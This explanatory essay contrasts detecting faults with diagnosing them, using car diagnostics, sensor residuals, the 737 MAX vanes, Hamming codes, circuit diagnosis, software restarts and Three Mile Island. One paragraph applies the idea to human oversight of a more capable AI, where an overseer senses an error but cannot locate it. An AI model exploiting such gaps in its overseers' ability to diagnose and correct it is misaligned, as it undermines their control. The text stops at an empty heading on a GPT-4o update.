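# Detecting that something is wrong versus diagnosing what to correct

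## What is the difference between detecting a fault and diagnosing it?

In the supervision of machines, industrial plants and other technical systems, detecting a fault means deciding that something is wrong. Diagnosing it means working out what is wrong, where and how badly, in enough detail that someone can choose a repair. Control engineers distinguish the two tasks because equipment that detects faults well often cannot diagnose them.

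A car's "Check Engine" light signals a fault without identifying it. Petrol cars sold in the United States since the 1996 model year carry a computer that tests virtually every component that can affect emissions, and switches on the light when it finds a malfunction. According to the California Air Resources Board's *On-Board Diagnostic II (OBD II) Systems Fact Sheet*, so many different problems can cause this that it is hard to generalise about how serious a lit lamp is. A driver who sees the light knows little more than that a fault exists, although blinking means the fault may be damaging the catalytic converter. The computer also stores details of the malfunction, which a technician uses to find the faulty part. Clemson University's pages on automotive electronics likewise describe the light as good for spotting problems quickly, with the specifics coming from a scan tool. The light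 alone is enough reason for a driver to pull over, but a technician needs the stored details to decide which part to replace.

### The terms

Much of the field's vocabulary goes back to a 1997 article by the control engineers Isermann and Ballé. In *Terminology in fault detection and diagnosis*, Isermann (2011) recounts that the definitions came out of coordinated work in a committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC). IFAC's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* reproduces them. The definitions below are in plainer words, with a leaking hose as the example.

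| Term | Meaning | In a car's cooling system |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A deviation of some property of the system from its acceptable condition | A coolant hose has a crack |
| Failure | A permanent loss of the system's ability to do its job | The engine overheats and seizes |
| Symptom | A change in something observable from its normal behaviour | The coolant runs hotter than usual |
| Detection | Establishing that a fault is present, and when | A warning light comes on |
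| Isolation | Establishing the kind of fault and its location | A mechanic finds the crack in the upper hose |
| Identification | Establishing the fault's size and how it changes over time | The crack is two centimetres long and growing |
| Diagnosis | Isolation and identification together | The mechanic knows what to repair |

*Model-based fault detection and diagnosis* (Isermann, 2004) describes a fault as a state that may lead to a failure. Detecting a fault is useful because it leaves time to prevent the failure. For example, a driver who stops when a hose cracks can save the engine. An error is the difference between a measured or computed value and the true one, such as the difference between a faulty thermometer's reading and the actual temperature.

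In practice, detecting a fault means establishing only that some fault is present. Its kind and location are determined in a later step called isolation, although IFAC's definition of detection, "determination of the faults present in a system", sounds as if it includes knowing which faults they are. Everyday usage is looser. Greg Stanley and Associates' *A Guide to Fault Detection and Diagnosis* treats diagnosis and isolation as synonyms, and sets the end point where "corrective action can be taken". That is a useful test because the available repairs determine how precisely a fault must be located. For example, a mechanic who always replaces the whole hose doesn't need to know how long the crack is.

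### Residuals and thresholds

The classical way to detect a fault is to set limits on a measurement and raise an alarm when the measurement crosses them. The alarm, or flag, signals that something is wrong but not where. Isermann describes limit checks as simple and reliable, but they react only after a fairly large change and usually do not permit a diagnosis. For example, a cracked hose or a broken water pump can make an engine overheat, so a high temperature alone does not show which part has failed.

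Model-based methods compare the system with a prediction instead. An engineer writes equations for how the healthy system behaves, feeds them the same inputs that the real system receives, and subtracts:

r = y − ŷ

Here y is the measurement, ŷ is the prediction and r is the residual. With a healthy system and a perfect model, r would be zero. Sensors are noisy and models are imperfect, so r varies even when nothing is wrong, and engineers need a statistical test to decide when a change in it is significant, as *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) explains. The simplest test raises an alarm when r is further from zero than a fixed threshold.

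A tighter threshold catches smaller faults but causes more false alarms. Frisk and Krysander (2017) note in *Structural methods for analysis and design of large-scale diagnosis systems* that engineers often start from a small false-alarm probability and set the threshold to match. A residual above the threshold is then good evidence of a fault. Frisk and Krysander's slide marks a residual below it with only a question mark, since the system may be healthy or the fault may be too small to show.

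### Two sensors, then three

Suppose two thermometers measure the same coolant. Write x for the true temperature, and f₁ and f₂ for whatever faults add to each reading (zero for a healthy thermometer). Leaving noise aside, the readings are y₁ = x + f₁ and y₂ = x + f₂, and their difference is

r₁₂ = y₁ − y₂ = f₁ − f₂

Subtracting one thermometer's reading from the other's cancels out the temperature they share, so you can detect a fault without knowing the true temperature. If the readings are 85 and 70 degrees and the threshold is 3, the residual is 15 and at least one thermometer must be faulty. But the residual would be the same whether thermometer 1 read 15 degrees too high or thermometer 2 read 15 degrees too low, so it can't identify the faulty one. The tutorial *Sensor Fault Diagnosis* raises the same question of how to tell which sensor is at fault when two that should agree suddenly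 differ.

The Boeing 737 MAX has two vanes on its nose that measure the angle of attack, the angle between the aeroplane and the oncoming air. In the two crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, a flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to erroneous data from one vane, without comparing it with data from the other. According to the summary of the 737 MAX review by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), the redesigned flight computers compare the two vanes and disable MCAS for the rest of the flight if the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. Boeing chose this threshold to allow for the sensors' tolerances and normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage.

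The computers can locate some vane faults. A break or short circuit in one vane's wiring shows up electrically, so the computers drop that vane and keep MCAS running on the other. A bent or miscalibrated vane sends readings that look valid, so the computers can detect the fault only because the two vanes disagree. They can't tell which vane is wrong, so the aircraft loses MCAS.

Now add a third thermometer, which reads 70.4. Three sensors give three pairwise residuals, a textbook example that Frisk and Krysander also use:

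- r₁₂ = y₁ − y₂ = 85 − 70 = 15
- r₁₃ = y₁ − y₃ = 85 − 70.4 = 14.6
- r₂₃ = y₂ − y₃ = 70 − 70.4 = −0.4

The two residuals that involve sensor 1 are over the threshold and the other one is not. If only one sensor is faulty, it must be sensor 1, and it reads about 15 degrees too high. The table below shows which residuals each single fault pushes over the threshold, with 1 for over and 0 for not over.

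| Residual | Sensor 1 faulty | Sensor 2 faulty | Sensor 3 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| r₁₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| r₂₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each column is the signature of a fault. *Fault detection and diagnosis (2019)* describes isolation as comparing the observed pattern with these columns to find the match.

### Detectability and isolability

The table defines both properties exactly. A fault is detectable if its column contains at least one 1, so that something trips when the fault occurs. It is isolable if its column differs from every other fault's column. With two thermometers, the table has a single row and both faults have the signature 1, so they are detectable but cannot be told apart.

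Kościelny, Syfert and colleagues (2016), in *Fault isolability with different forms of the faults–symptoms relation*, give an upper limit on the number of faults that residuals can distinguish. J residuals, each either tripped or quiet, can form 2^J patterns. The all-quiet pattern belongs to the healthy system, which leaves 2^J − 1 for faults, so three residuals can separate at most seven faults. Real systems usually separate fewer. In the thermometer example, r₂₃ equals r₁₃ − r₁₂, so, noise aside, no fault can make only one residual nonzero.

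Kościelny and colleagues also give an example in which detecting a fault often doesn't show what to repair. Water flows into one tank, on to a second and out again, with sensors for the inflow and both levels. The example covers seven faults and uses three residuals. All seven faults are detectable, but only one, a clog between the tanks, has a unique signature. A leak in the second tank has the same signature as a clog in its outlet, and faults in the two level sensors also share a signature. A leak in the first tank has the same signature as a broken flow meter, so an engineer who sees it knows that something is wrong but not whether to mend the tank or replace the meter. A fourth residual, computed from the same measurements, separates the two level sensor faults but not the other two pairs.

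The *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide (2017)* points out that detectability can be checked one fault at a time, whereas isolability depends on all the faults together. Adding a fault to the list of possible faults therefore never makes an existing one undetectable, but it does make an existing one unisolable if the two have the same column.

Engineers can distinguish more faults with the same residuals by recording each residual's direction and size as well as whether it crossed its threshold. Isermann reports a system that used eight such graded symptoms to distinguish ten faults in a valve that regulates cabin pressure in passenger aircraft. The other remedy is to take more measurements. In an electric motor that Frisk and Krysander analyse, engineers can't distinguish a change in electrical resistance from a fault in the current sensor without adding another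 sensor.

Matching columns relies on assumptions that can fail, such as that only one fault is present. Suppose the coolant really is at 85 degrees, and sensors 2 and 3 are both reading about 15 degrees low. The readings are the same as before, so the alarm correctly signals a fault, but the table points to sensor 1, the only healthy one. Large operations such as refineries usually have several problems outstanding at once, according to Greg Stanley and Associates.

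Column matching also assumes that every residual that should trip does trip. If sensor 1 drifts only slightly, r₁₂ might reach 3.5 while r₁₃ stops at 2.5, below the threshold. The pattern is then 1, 0, 0, which matches no column. Frisk and Krysander favour a more cautious reading that counts only tripped residuals as evidence, which here leaves sensors 1 and 2 as suspects. In their illustration, which uses a different set of faults, one residual trips half a second after a fault occurs, detecting it but leaving two candidates. Another trips four seconds after the fault and isolates it by leaving only one candidate.

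When two sensors disagree, a good enough model of how each should behave can show which one is faulty without a third sensor. This is close to what IFAC calls analytic redundancy. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes such a system for the 737-10, which was still awaiting certification in June 2026. Five monitors check each vane against how it should behave in specific situations. At takeoff, for example, a healthy vane swings briefly to a high value. A vane that has hit a bird may jump to a very high value and lose its anti-ice current.

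The existing alert, "AOA DISAGREE", shows only that the vanes differ, and the crew then follows a checklist for unreliable airspeed. The new alert, "AOA FAIL", shows whether the left or the right vane has failed. Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records and concluded that the monitors would have caught every vane failure the engineers found. The result is encouraging, but it covers only the kinds of failure already on record.

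### From detection to repair

The full process consists of detection, isolation, identification, repair, and verification, which checks that the repair succeeded. After a car is repaired, for example, its computer has to rerun its self-tests, which can take about a week of normal driving. The car cannot pass California's emissions inspection until enough of them are complete. This kind of verification uses the same tests as detection, so someone who can only detect faults can also check whether a repair worked, but cannot determine which repair to make.

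Detecting a fault without diagnosing it is enough for what IFAC calls protection, which means suppressing dangerous behaviour or avoiding its consequences. Examples are disabling MCAS when the vanes disagree and pulling over when the engine light blinks. Detection is occasionally enough for a repair too, as when restarting a frozen computer fixes it and nobody learns the cause.

A person overseeing an AI can also detect a fault without being able to diagnose it. Suppose an overseer reads a long piece of reasoning from a system that reasons better than any human. Something about it seems wrong to her, but she cannot say which step is wrong, or why. Her sense may be reliable, as some experts' hunches appear to be, but it doesn't show what to fix. Supervision by someone whose judgements may be reliable but who cannot say what they rest on is intuitive oversight. Its value depends on correctability,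 which is how far the overseer's response can bring the system to the right result rather than merely stop it. A driver who sees a warning light can take the car to a technician with a scan tool, but it is unclear how much an overseer can correct when all she has is a sense that something is wrong.

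## Why is finding a fault harder than noticing it?

Finding a fault is harder than noticing it because it requires working out which of the possible faults caused the problem, not just whether there is one. This takes more information and often far more computation. Mathematicians have worked out the difference exactly for errors in digital data.

According to *Richard Hamming and the Hamming Code*, Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, left a long calculation running over a weekend in 1947 and found on Monday that an early error had ended it. The machine could detect that an error had occurred, so he reasoned that there must be a way to locate the error and have the machine correct it.

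*Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (Hamming, 1950) describes two relay computers that Bell built for the Aberdeen Proving Ground. They had 8,900 relays between them and suffered two or three relay failures a day. Built-in checks caught the failures, but the machines ran unattended at night and at weekends, and their computations frequently halted.

### One check bit or three

The simplest check on a string of bits is a parity bit. For the data 1011, the sender adds a fifth bit to make the number of 1s even, giving 10111. If one bit flips in transmission, the number of 1s becomes odd and the receiver can detect the error. But flipping any of the five bits has the same effect, so the receiver can't determine which one flipped. One parity bit is enough to detect a single flip in data of any length, although longer strings are more likely to contain two flips, which a parity check can't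 detect.

To locate an error, Hamming used several parity checks on overlapping groups of bits. As with residuals, k checks can form 2^k patterns, one of which means "no error". Every bit needs a pattern of its own, including the check bits, since they can flip too. For m data bits this requires

2^k ≥ m + k + 1

Four data bits need three check bits to correct a single flip, because 2³ = 4 + 3 + 1. This gives the Hamming (7,4) code, which has seven bits in total. The number of check bits grows slowly, with 11 data bits needing four and 57 needing six, but detecting a single flip always takes only one.

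The (7,4) code puts check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4, and data bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. The first check covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, the second covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. The sender sets each check bit so that its group contains an even number of 1s. For the data 1011, check bits 1, 2 and 4 are 0, 1 and 0, so the codeword is 0110011.

The receiver recounts the 1s in each group and writes 0 for an even count and 1 for an odd one. The table shows the outcome when one bit flips and when two do.

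| Check | Positions | Bit 5 flips (0110111) | Bits 5 and 6 flip (0110101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 → 0 |
| Second | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 1, 1 → 0 | 1, 1, 0, 1 → 1 |
| First | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 → 1 |
| Read downwards | | 101, binary for 5 | 011, binary for 3 |

When only bit 5 flips, the three results form the number 5. The receiver flips bit 5 back and recovers the data. Hamming chose the groups so that this works for any single flip.

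### When the diagnosis is wrong

When bits 5 and 6 both flip, the check results form the number 3, even though bit 3 is correct. A decoder that assumes a single error flips bit 3 anyway and produces 0100101, the codeword for the data 0101. The sender's number was 11, and the receiver now has 5. Two of the four data bits were wrong before the decoder changed bit 3, and now three are. All three checks also pass, so they no longer reveal an error. Any two flips in this code cause the decoder to change a third, correct bit.

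A receiver that used the same seven bits only to detect errors would have caught the double error and could have asked for the message again, so here a wrong diagnosis does more harm than no diagnosis. How much this matters depends on how often errors occur together. If each bit flips independently one time in 100, about 3% of damaged words contain two or more flips, and correction is usually worth attempting. If each bit flips one time in ten, about 29% do.

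The example also shows a limit to verifying a repair by rerunning the checks that detected the fault. The decoder selects a repair that will make the checks pass, so their passing is no evidence that it changed the right bit.

Hamming's remedy was an eighth bit that makes the total number of 1s even. One flip makes the total odd. Two flips leave it even but cause at least one of the other checks to fail, so the receiver can detect the double error and avoid making a wrong correction. The extra bit doesn't help locate the two errors. Three flips also make the total odd, so the receiver can still mistake them for one.

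### The general rule

The distance between two codewords is the number of positions in which they differ. A code's minimum distance, d, is the smallest distance between any two of its codewords. Errors go undetected only if they turn one codeword into another, which requires changing at least d positions. A code can therefore detect any d − 1 errors.

Errors are corrected by replacing the received word with the nearest codeword. After t flips, the received word differs from the sent codeword in t positions and from every other codeword in at least d − t. The sent codeword is sure to be the nearest only if t is smaller than d − t. The largest such t is ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.

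| Minimum distance d | Errors it can detect | Errors it can correct instead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (one parity bit) | 1 | 0 |
| 3 (Hamming's seven bits) | 2 | 1 |
| 4 (with the eighth bit) | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

A designer can also split a code's capacity between detecting and correcting errors. Hamming notes that a code with distance 5 can correct two errors, correct one and detect up to three, or detect four and correct none. Locating errors instead of only detecting them thus roughly halves the number that a code can handle. That reduction is fairly modest, and the extra computation can be a much bigger drawback.

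### Quick to test, slow to locate

Most practical codes are linear, meaning that all their checks are sums like the parity checks above. Write c for the codeword sent, e for the pattern of flips and y = c + e for the word received, with 1 + 1 = 0. Collect the checks in a matrix H, so that Hc = 0 for every codeword. The receiver computes

Hy = Hc + He = He

The result is the syndrome. The message cancels out of it, as the true temperature cancelled out of the residual of the two thermometers, and only the effect of the errors remains. Testing for an error means checking whether the syndrome is zero. For a word of 1,000 bits with 500 checks, this takes at most about half a million additions, which a computer does almost instantly.

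Finding the error means working back from the syndrome to e, but many patterns of flips give the same syndrome. In the (7,4) code, each syndrome has 16 possible patterns. The syndrome 011 could come from a flip in bit 3 alone, from two flips (bits 1 and 2, 4 and 7, or 5 and 6), or from 12 larger combinations. The decoder picks bit 3 because one flip is more likely than two. With 500 data bits, there are 2^500 patterns for each syndrome, so a computer cannot try them all and needs a shortcut.

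There is probably no fast method for finding the flips that works for every linear code. In *On the inherent intractability of certain coding problems*, Berlekamp, McEliece and Van Tilborg (1978) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some pattern of at most w flips produces a given syndrome. Checking a proposed pattern is quick, since it only requires computing the syndrome and counting the flips. But a fast method for finding such patterns would also give a fast method for every other problem whose answers are quick to check, including many for which decades of work have produced none. The proof, in their words, "strongly suggests, but does not rigorously imply" that no such method exists.

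Later work has mostly shown that the problem is hard in more cases. Guruswami and Vardy (2004), in *Maximum-Likelihood Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes is NP-hard*, review proofs that it stays hard even with unlimited time to study the code beforehand, and also when the decoder may return a pattern with, say, ten times as many flips as necessary. They then prove that it is hard even for Reed–Solomon codes, which have a great deal of helpful structure. Vardy (1997), in *The intractability of computing the minimum distance of a code*, had already shown that even computing a code's minimum distance, which determines how many errors it can correct, is NP-hard.

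Nothing published since has overturned the 1978 result. *Mathematics and Efficiency of Song's CVP Hardness Reduction* (2026) restates it as current. In *On the NP-Hardness of Rank-Metric Minimum Distance and Syndrome Decoding*, Gandikota, Jha and Venkitesh (2026) prove a similar hardness result for codes that measure the size of an error differently. Their result holds whatever fixed fraction of the codeword is data.

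However, these proofs concern the worst case. Guruswami and Vardy point out that fast algorithms do decode Reed–Solomon codes when the number of errors is small enough, up to half the minimum distance and well beyond it. Small changes to a code can also affect how hard it is to decode. *Cycle Codes and Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (2026) considers a family of codes for which finding the nearest codeword is fast when the code uses two symbols and NP-hard when it uses three or more. For the colour code, which protects quantum computers, *Minimum Weight Decoding in the Colour Code is NP-hard* (2026) proves hardness using a case where the number of errors exceeds half the minimum distance, and leaves open a version of the problem with fewer errors. Finding faults is therefore often practical when there are few of them and the system was designed to make them findable, but most systems outside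 coding theory were not designed that way.

Detection is also easier than correction in a way that doesn't depend on any unproved belief about NP-complete problems. Suppose the receiver may read only a fixed number of bits, however long the codeword is. *Locally Testable Codes with constant rate, distance, and locality* (2021) constructs codes for which such a check can detect errors, even when data fill any chosen fraction of the codeword below 100%. Correction on the same terms is impossible for linear codes. *High rate locally-correctable and locally-testable codes with sub-polynomial query complexity* (2015) cites proofs that if a fixed number of reads is enough to recover any chosen bit, the fraction left for data must shrink towards zero as the code gets longer. However, the check's chance of detecting errors is proportional to the share of wrong bits, so it will usually miss a single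 flipped bit in a long message.

### A circuit with one wrong output

A decoder has to work with the bits that it received, whereas a technician can open a machine and take more measurements. Both de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, and Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, show how to do this systematically, using the same small circuit. It has three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, and two adders, A1 and A2. With the inputs in the example, the parts should produce:

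- M1: X = 3 × 2 = 6
- M2: Y = 2 × 3 = 6
- M3: Z = 2 × 3 = 6
- A1: F = X + Y = 12
- A2: G = Y + Z = 12

The technician measures F = 10 and G = 12. Since F should be 12, something is broken, and detection is complete.

Isolation begins with conflicts, which are sets of parts that cannot all be working. If A1, M1 and M2 all worked, F would be 12, so those three form a conflict. The second conflict is less obvious. If M1 and M3 both work, X and Z are both 6. If the two adders also work, each adds 6 to the same Y, so F and G must be equal. They aren't, so A1, A2, M1 and M3 cannot all be working, whether or not M2 works.

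A diagnosis must include at least one part from every conflict. Reiter adds a principle of parsimony: it should include no part that the explanation can do without. Four minimal diagnoses remain:

- {A1}: the first adder gets its sum wrong.
- {M1}: the first multiplier produces 4.
- {M2, M3}: M2 produces 4 and M3 produces 8, so their errors cancel in G.
- {M2, A2}: M2 produces 4, and A2 adds 4 and 6 to get 12.

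The last two diagnoses show why a correct output doesn't prove that the parts behind it work. Each of the five parts may be working or broken, which makes 32 combinations. The two readings exclude only five: no broken parts, M2 alone, M3 alone, A2 alone, and M3 with A2. The other 27 all contain at least one of the minimal diagnoses, and any of them could be true.

One more measurement helps a lot if the technician chooses it well. De Kleer and Williams recommend measuring X first, because the two most likely explanations, {A1} and {M1}, imply different values for it. Y would be a poor first choice because both explanations imply that it is 6.

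| Reading of X | Minimal diagnoses that remain |
|---|---|
| 4 | {M1} |
| 6 | {A1}, {M2, M3}, {M2, A2} |
| Any other value | {A1, M1}, {M1, M2, M3}, {M1, M2, A2} |

If X is 4, the simplest explanation is that M1 is broken. If X is 6, the next step is to measure Y. If Y is 6, that suggests A1 is broken. If Y is 4, that suggests M2 and one other part are broken, and measuring Z shows which other part. Finding the fault can therefore take three more measurements after it has been detected.

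Extra measurements don't always shorten the list of possible diagnoses. Reiter considers a technician who measures Y first and gets 5, which none of the four diagnoses predicts. Four new diagnoses replace them, each with three broken parts instead of one or two. The reading is still useful because M2 appears in all four and must be broken, but the repair now looks bigger.

### Knowing the parts and guessing how many are broken

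The technician could detect the fault without knowing how the circuit worked inside. It was enough to know that F should be 12, which a calculator or a second copy of the circuit could have shown. Isolating the fault required a model of what each part does and how the parts connect. De Kleer and Williams's method needs only a description of how each part behaves when it works, not of the ways it can break. But the list of parts has to be complete. Reiter acknowledges that his theory cannot handle bridge faults, which are accidental connections between wires, because it needs a fixed list of the components that might fail. A stray connection can still produce a wrong output and so be detected, but the diagnosis will then identify working parts as faulty.

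As with the three thermometers, isolation usually relies on an assumption about how many faults there are. Frisk (2020) points out in *TSFS06 Diagnos och övervakning* that every additional part doubles the number of combinations of working and broken parts, so 20 parts give about a million. If only one part can be broken, there are 20 possibilities. Reiter defends the preference for single faults by arguing that parts normally fail independently. If each part has a 1 in 100 chance of being broken, any particular pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of both being broken. The argument holds unless something such as a power surge damages several parts at once.

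In the circuit, assuming a single fault leaves only A1 and M1 as suspects, and measuring X decides between them. But if M2 and M3 are the broken parts, X is 6, and the technician replaces A1, which was working. F is still 10, so she learns that she replaced the wrong part and can look again. The decoder that flipped bit 3 relied on the same assumption, but its wrong repair made every check pass, so there was no sign of the mistake.

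## What can be put right without knowing the cause?

A technician who can't tell which part of a circuit board is broken can replace the whole board. She only needs to know that the board is faulty, because replacing it removes the fault. Several other common repairs work the same way. Someone replaces a bad message, program state or software version with a good one, and may never learn what was wrong with the old one.

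### Sending it again

The simplest of these repairs is to repeat the operation. A receiver that finds an error in a message can request another copy from the sender, and if the error came from random noise, the new copy will probably be correct.

Requesting a new copy can work better than locating the error. Suppose each bit in Hamming's seven-bit code flips independently one time in 100. A receiver that uses the three checks to correct errors ends up with wrong data in about one word in 490, because any word with two or more flips comes out wrong. A receiver that uses the checks only to detect errors, and requests a new copy whenever one fails, accepts a wrong word only if the flips turn one codeword into another. This takes at least three flips and happens in about one accepted word in 137,000. This method needs about 7% more transmissions.

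Asking for a message again corrects an error only if the sender still has the message and the noise differs from one attempt to the next. If a broken wire turns the fifth bit of every word into a 0, a word whose fifth bit should be 1 will arrive with the same error each time.

### Restarting

Restarting a program clears away whatever has gone wrong in its memory since it started, such as two processes each waiting for the other. *Microreboot* (Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues, 2004) explains why this often works when nobody knows the cause. A restart frees memory that the program failed to release, and it doesn't depend on the faulty program working properly. It also returns the software to its starting state, which is often the state that developers understand and have tested best. The paper cites an estimate that up to 80% of bugs in live systems have no fix available when they appear. Operators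 of large internet services therefore get the service running first and diagnose the failure later.

Fox's page *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)* lists many papers from a line of research that treats software failures as inevitable. In one of them, *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots*, Candea, Cutler and Fox (2004) argue that researchers should therefore work on making recovery faster. Since recovery can fail too, they restart the smallest possible set of components first, then restart a larger set if that doesn't help.

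To test the idea, Candea and colleagues built an auction site modelled on eBay out of small components that could be restarted separately, a technique they call microrebooting. They kept all important data outside the components, in databases and similar stores, so that a restart wouldn't erase it. Then they introduced 26 kinds of fault, including memory leaks, infinite loops and corrupted data. A recovery program restarted individual components first, then the whole application, then the server process and finally the operating system. If nothing worked, it called a human.

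For 19 of the 26 kinds of fault, nothing larger than a component had to be restarted before the site could serve users again. A typical component took about half a second to restart, while the server process took 19 seconds. In a trial with 500 simulated users, an average of 78 requests failed each time the recovery program restarted components, compared with 3,917 each time it restarted the server process.

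Choosing a component to restart does require some isolation. The recovery program had a record of which components helped produce each web page, and it treated those behind the failing pages as suspects. This method was crude and often raised false alarms, but a mistake wasted only about half a second. Locating the fault roughly made the repair much quicker, but restarting everything would have fixed most of these faults without any isolation.

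Other components can hide a short restart from users by waiting and repeating their requests. This is safe only for requests that have the same effect whether they run once or twice. Displaying an item again is harmless, but repeating a charge would bill the customer twice, so the program has to undo the first attempt before making the second.

### Replacing the unit or going back a version

Replacing a whole unit costs more than replacing only the faulty part, but the larger the unit, the less anyone has to know about where the fault is. A driver who replaces the entire car doesn't need to know which part failed, but few drivers can afford to do that when a hose cracks.

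When one server in a group fails, internet companies similarly send its users to the healthy servers (failover) and restart the failed one. In Candea and colleagues' tests on groups of up to eight servers, about 2,280 requests still failed when the whole server process restarted, mostly because the healthy servers, though working normally, had no record of what the redirected users had been doing.

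A rollback replaces the current version or state of a system with an earlier one that worked. For example, if a program crashes halfway through recording a bid, the database automatically undoes the half-finished changes, whatever caused the crash. For larger rollbacks, someone must have kept a copy of the earlier state and have good reason to think it was sound. A rollback also discards every good change made since the earlier state.

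### Handing over to something simpler

Another approach is to keep a simple, trusted system ready to take over from a complicated one. The computer scientist Lui Sha described such a design, now known as the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). According to Crenshaw (2008), it combines two algorithms to get the safety of the simple one and the features of the complicated one.

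Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complicated to prove correct, and a slow one, bubble sort, that they have proved correct. They combine the two as follows:

1. The fast program may rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any.
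2. A timer stops it if it takes too long.
3. A checker goes through the result once to see whether it is in order.
4. If the result is late or out of order, bubble sort does the job instead.

The final list is correctly sorted however badly the fast program behaves, and nobody has to find the bug. Sha points out that the guarantee would hold even if a human did the fast sorting.

Sorting is a convenient case because checking an answer is easy. An aircraft's computer may be able to predict whether the aircraft would remain stable after a steering command, but it often can't determine whether the command is the right one. Sha's design rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest. This keeps the aircraft safe, although some of the accepted commands may still be poor ones.

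Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal one is complex and performs better. The second is simpler and uses control rules that Boeing developed for the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. While the normal controller is flying, it should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the simple one can handle, so the alarm has to come before the aircraft leaves that range. The normal controller also must not be able to corrupt the simple one, which has to respond in time and work despite any faults the designers have allowed for.

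### Cooling the reactor before diagnosing the accident

Nuclear power plants in the United States rewrote their emergency procedures in a similar way after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The account below follows the President's Commission on the Accident at TMI.

Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor's cooling water heated up and its pressure rose, so a relief valve opened, as it should have. Within seconds the reactor shut itself down, but its fuel kept producing heat and still needed cooling. The valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water poured out.

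A light in the control room showed that the electric power holding the valve open was off, so the operators assumed that the valve had closed. About 100 alarms sounded within minutes. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," one operator, Craig Faust, later told the Commission, because it gave them no useful information. Eight minutes in, the operators discovered that two other closed valves were blocking the emergency supply to the steam generators, and they opened them. This was a real fault and a correct repair, but it had no significant effect on the outcome.

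Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute to the reactor's cooling system. The operators judged how much water the system held by the level in a tank called the pressurizer. Because that level was rising, they concluded that the system was getting too full, which they had been trained to avoid. So they turned off one pump and cut the other's flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.

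In fact the system was losing water. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. The falling pressure and the heat of the pipe leading from the stuck valve should have alerted the operators to a leak, but they thought the pipe was still warm from the valve's brief opening. The core overheated and was badly damaged.

The Commission concluded that the accident would have been a minor inconvenience if the operators had left the emergency pumps on. The pumps had started without anyone knowing about the stuck valve. They could have kept the core covered while the operators looked for the leak, but the operators turned them down because they had misdiagnosed the problem.

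Operators at the time had to diagnose the event before they could select the procedure for it, according to the NRC's *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission on the Accident* (1989), a ten-year review by the US nuclear regulator. If they misdiagnosed the event, they followed the wrong instructions. Lochbaum (2016) adds in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* that even a correct diagnosis didn't help much if the equipment the procedure called for had broken down.

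In the early 1980s, reactor manufacturers and utilities reanalysed the possible accidents and developed symptom-based procedures. Under these procedures, operators first make the plant stable and safe, then work out what has failed. If too little water is reaching the core, for example, they first add more, whether the cause is a stuck valve or a broken pipe. They still have to find the leak, but they can do so while the core is cool.

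The Commission had recommended that emergency procedures include clearer instructions for diagnosis. The new procedures kept diagnosis but moved it to second place, and the NRC required plants to give operators more simulator practice at it.

A symptom-based procedure works only if the symptom points to the right action. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, which assessed the new approach, considered it promising in theory but raised a concern about different accidents that share symptoms. For example, the pressurizer level can rise because the system is too full or because the water in the reactor is boiling, and the two call for opposite actions. A rule based on that level alone would have led to the same mistake the operators made at Three Mile Island. Pressure and temperature together are a better guide, because they determine whether water boils. Engineers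 therefore have to analyse the possible accidents in advance to decide which symptoms to use, which is partly why symptom-based procedures spare the operators some diagnosis during an emergency.

### When these repairs work

All these repairs replace something without anyone finding out exactly what was wrong with it. This works only if the fault is temporary or lies inside the thing replaced. The replacement must also be sound, so a rollback needs a good earlier state, and a fallback needs a simpler system that does the job well enough. Finally, there must be time to make the change before the damage is done.

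**Restarting can leave wrong data behind.** Candea and colleagues introduced faults into a website, including one that replaced correct data with wrong data that looked valid, for example by swapping two users' identification numbers. Restarting components got the site running again, but it often left wrong entries in the database that someone had to correct by hand. They call getting the service running "resuscitation" and reserve "recovery" for cases where the data are also right. These data errors are also hard to detect. Their simpler detector looked for error messages and obvious oddities, and would have missed a changed bid amount. They caught errors like that only by comparing the site's responses with those of a healthy copy.

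**There is no good earlier state.** Suppose a company keeps nightly backups for 30 days and discovers an error that began corrupting its records six weeks ago. Every backup contains the error, so restoring one won't remove it.

**The fallback can be too slow.** Checking that a million items are in order takes about a million comparisons, but sorting them with bubble sort may take about 500 billion. At a billion comparisons a second, that is more than eight minutes, so the correct answer would come too late for anyone who needed it within a second.

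**The repair comes too late.** At Three Mile Island, the operators stopped the leak at 6:22 a.m. by closing a backup valve below the stuck one. It is unclear who suggested this. One operator, Edward Frederick, once testified that they closed it because they could think of nothing else to do, in which case they fixed the leak without diagnosing it. But by then the stuck valve had been open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and the top of the core was already out of the water. The operators waited almost another hour before turning the emergency pumps back up, and the damage continued.

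### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

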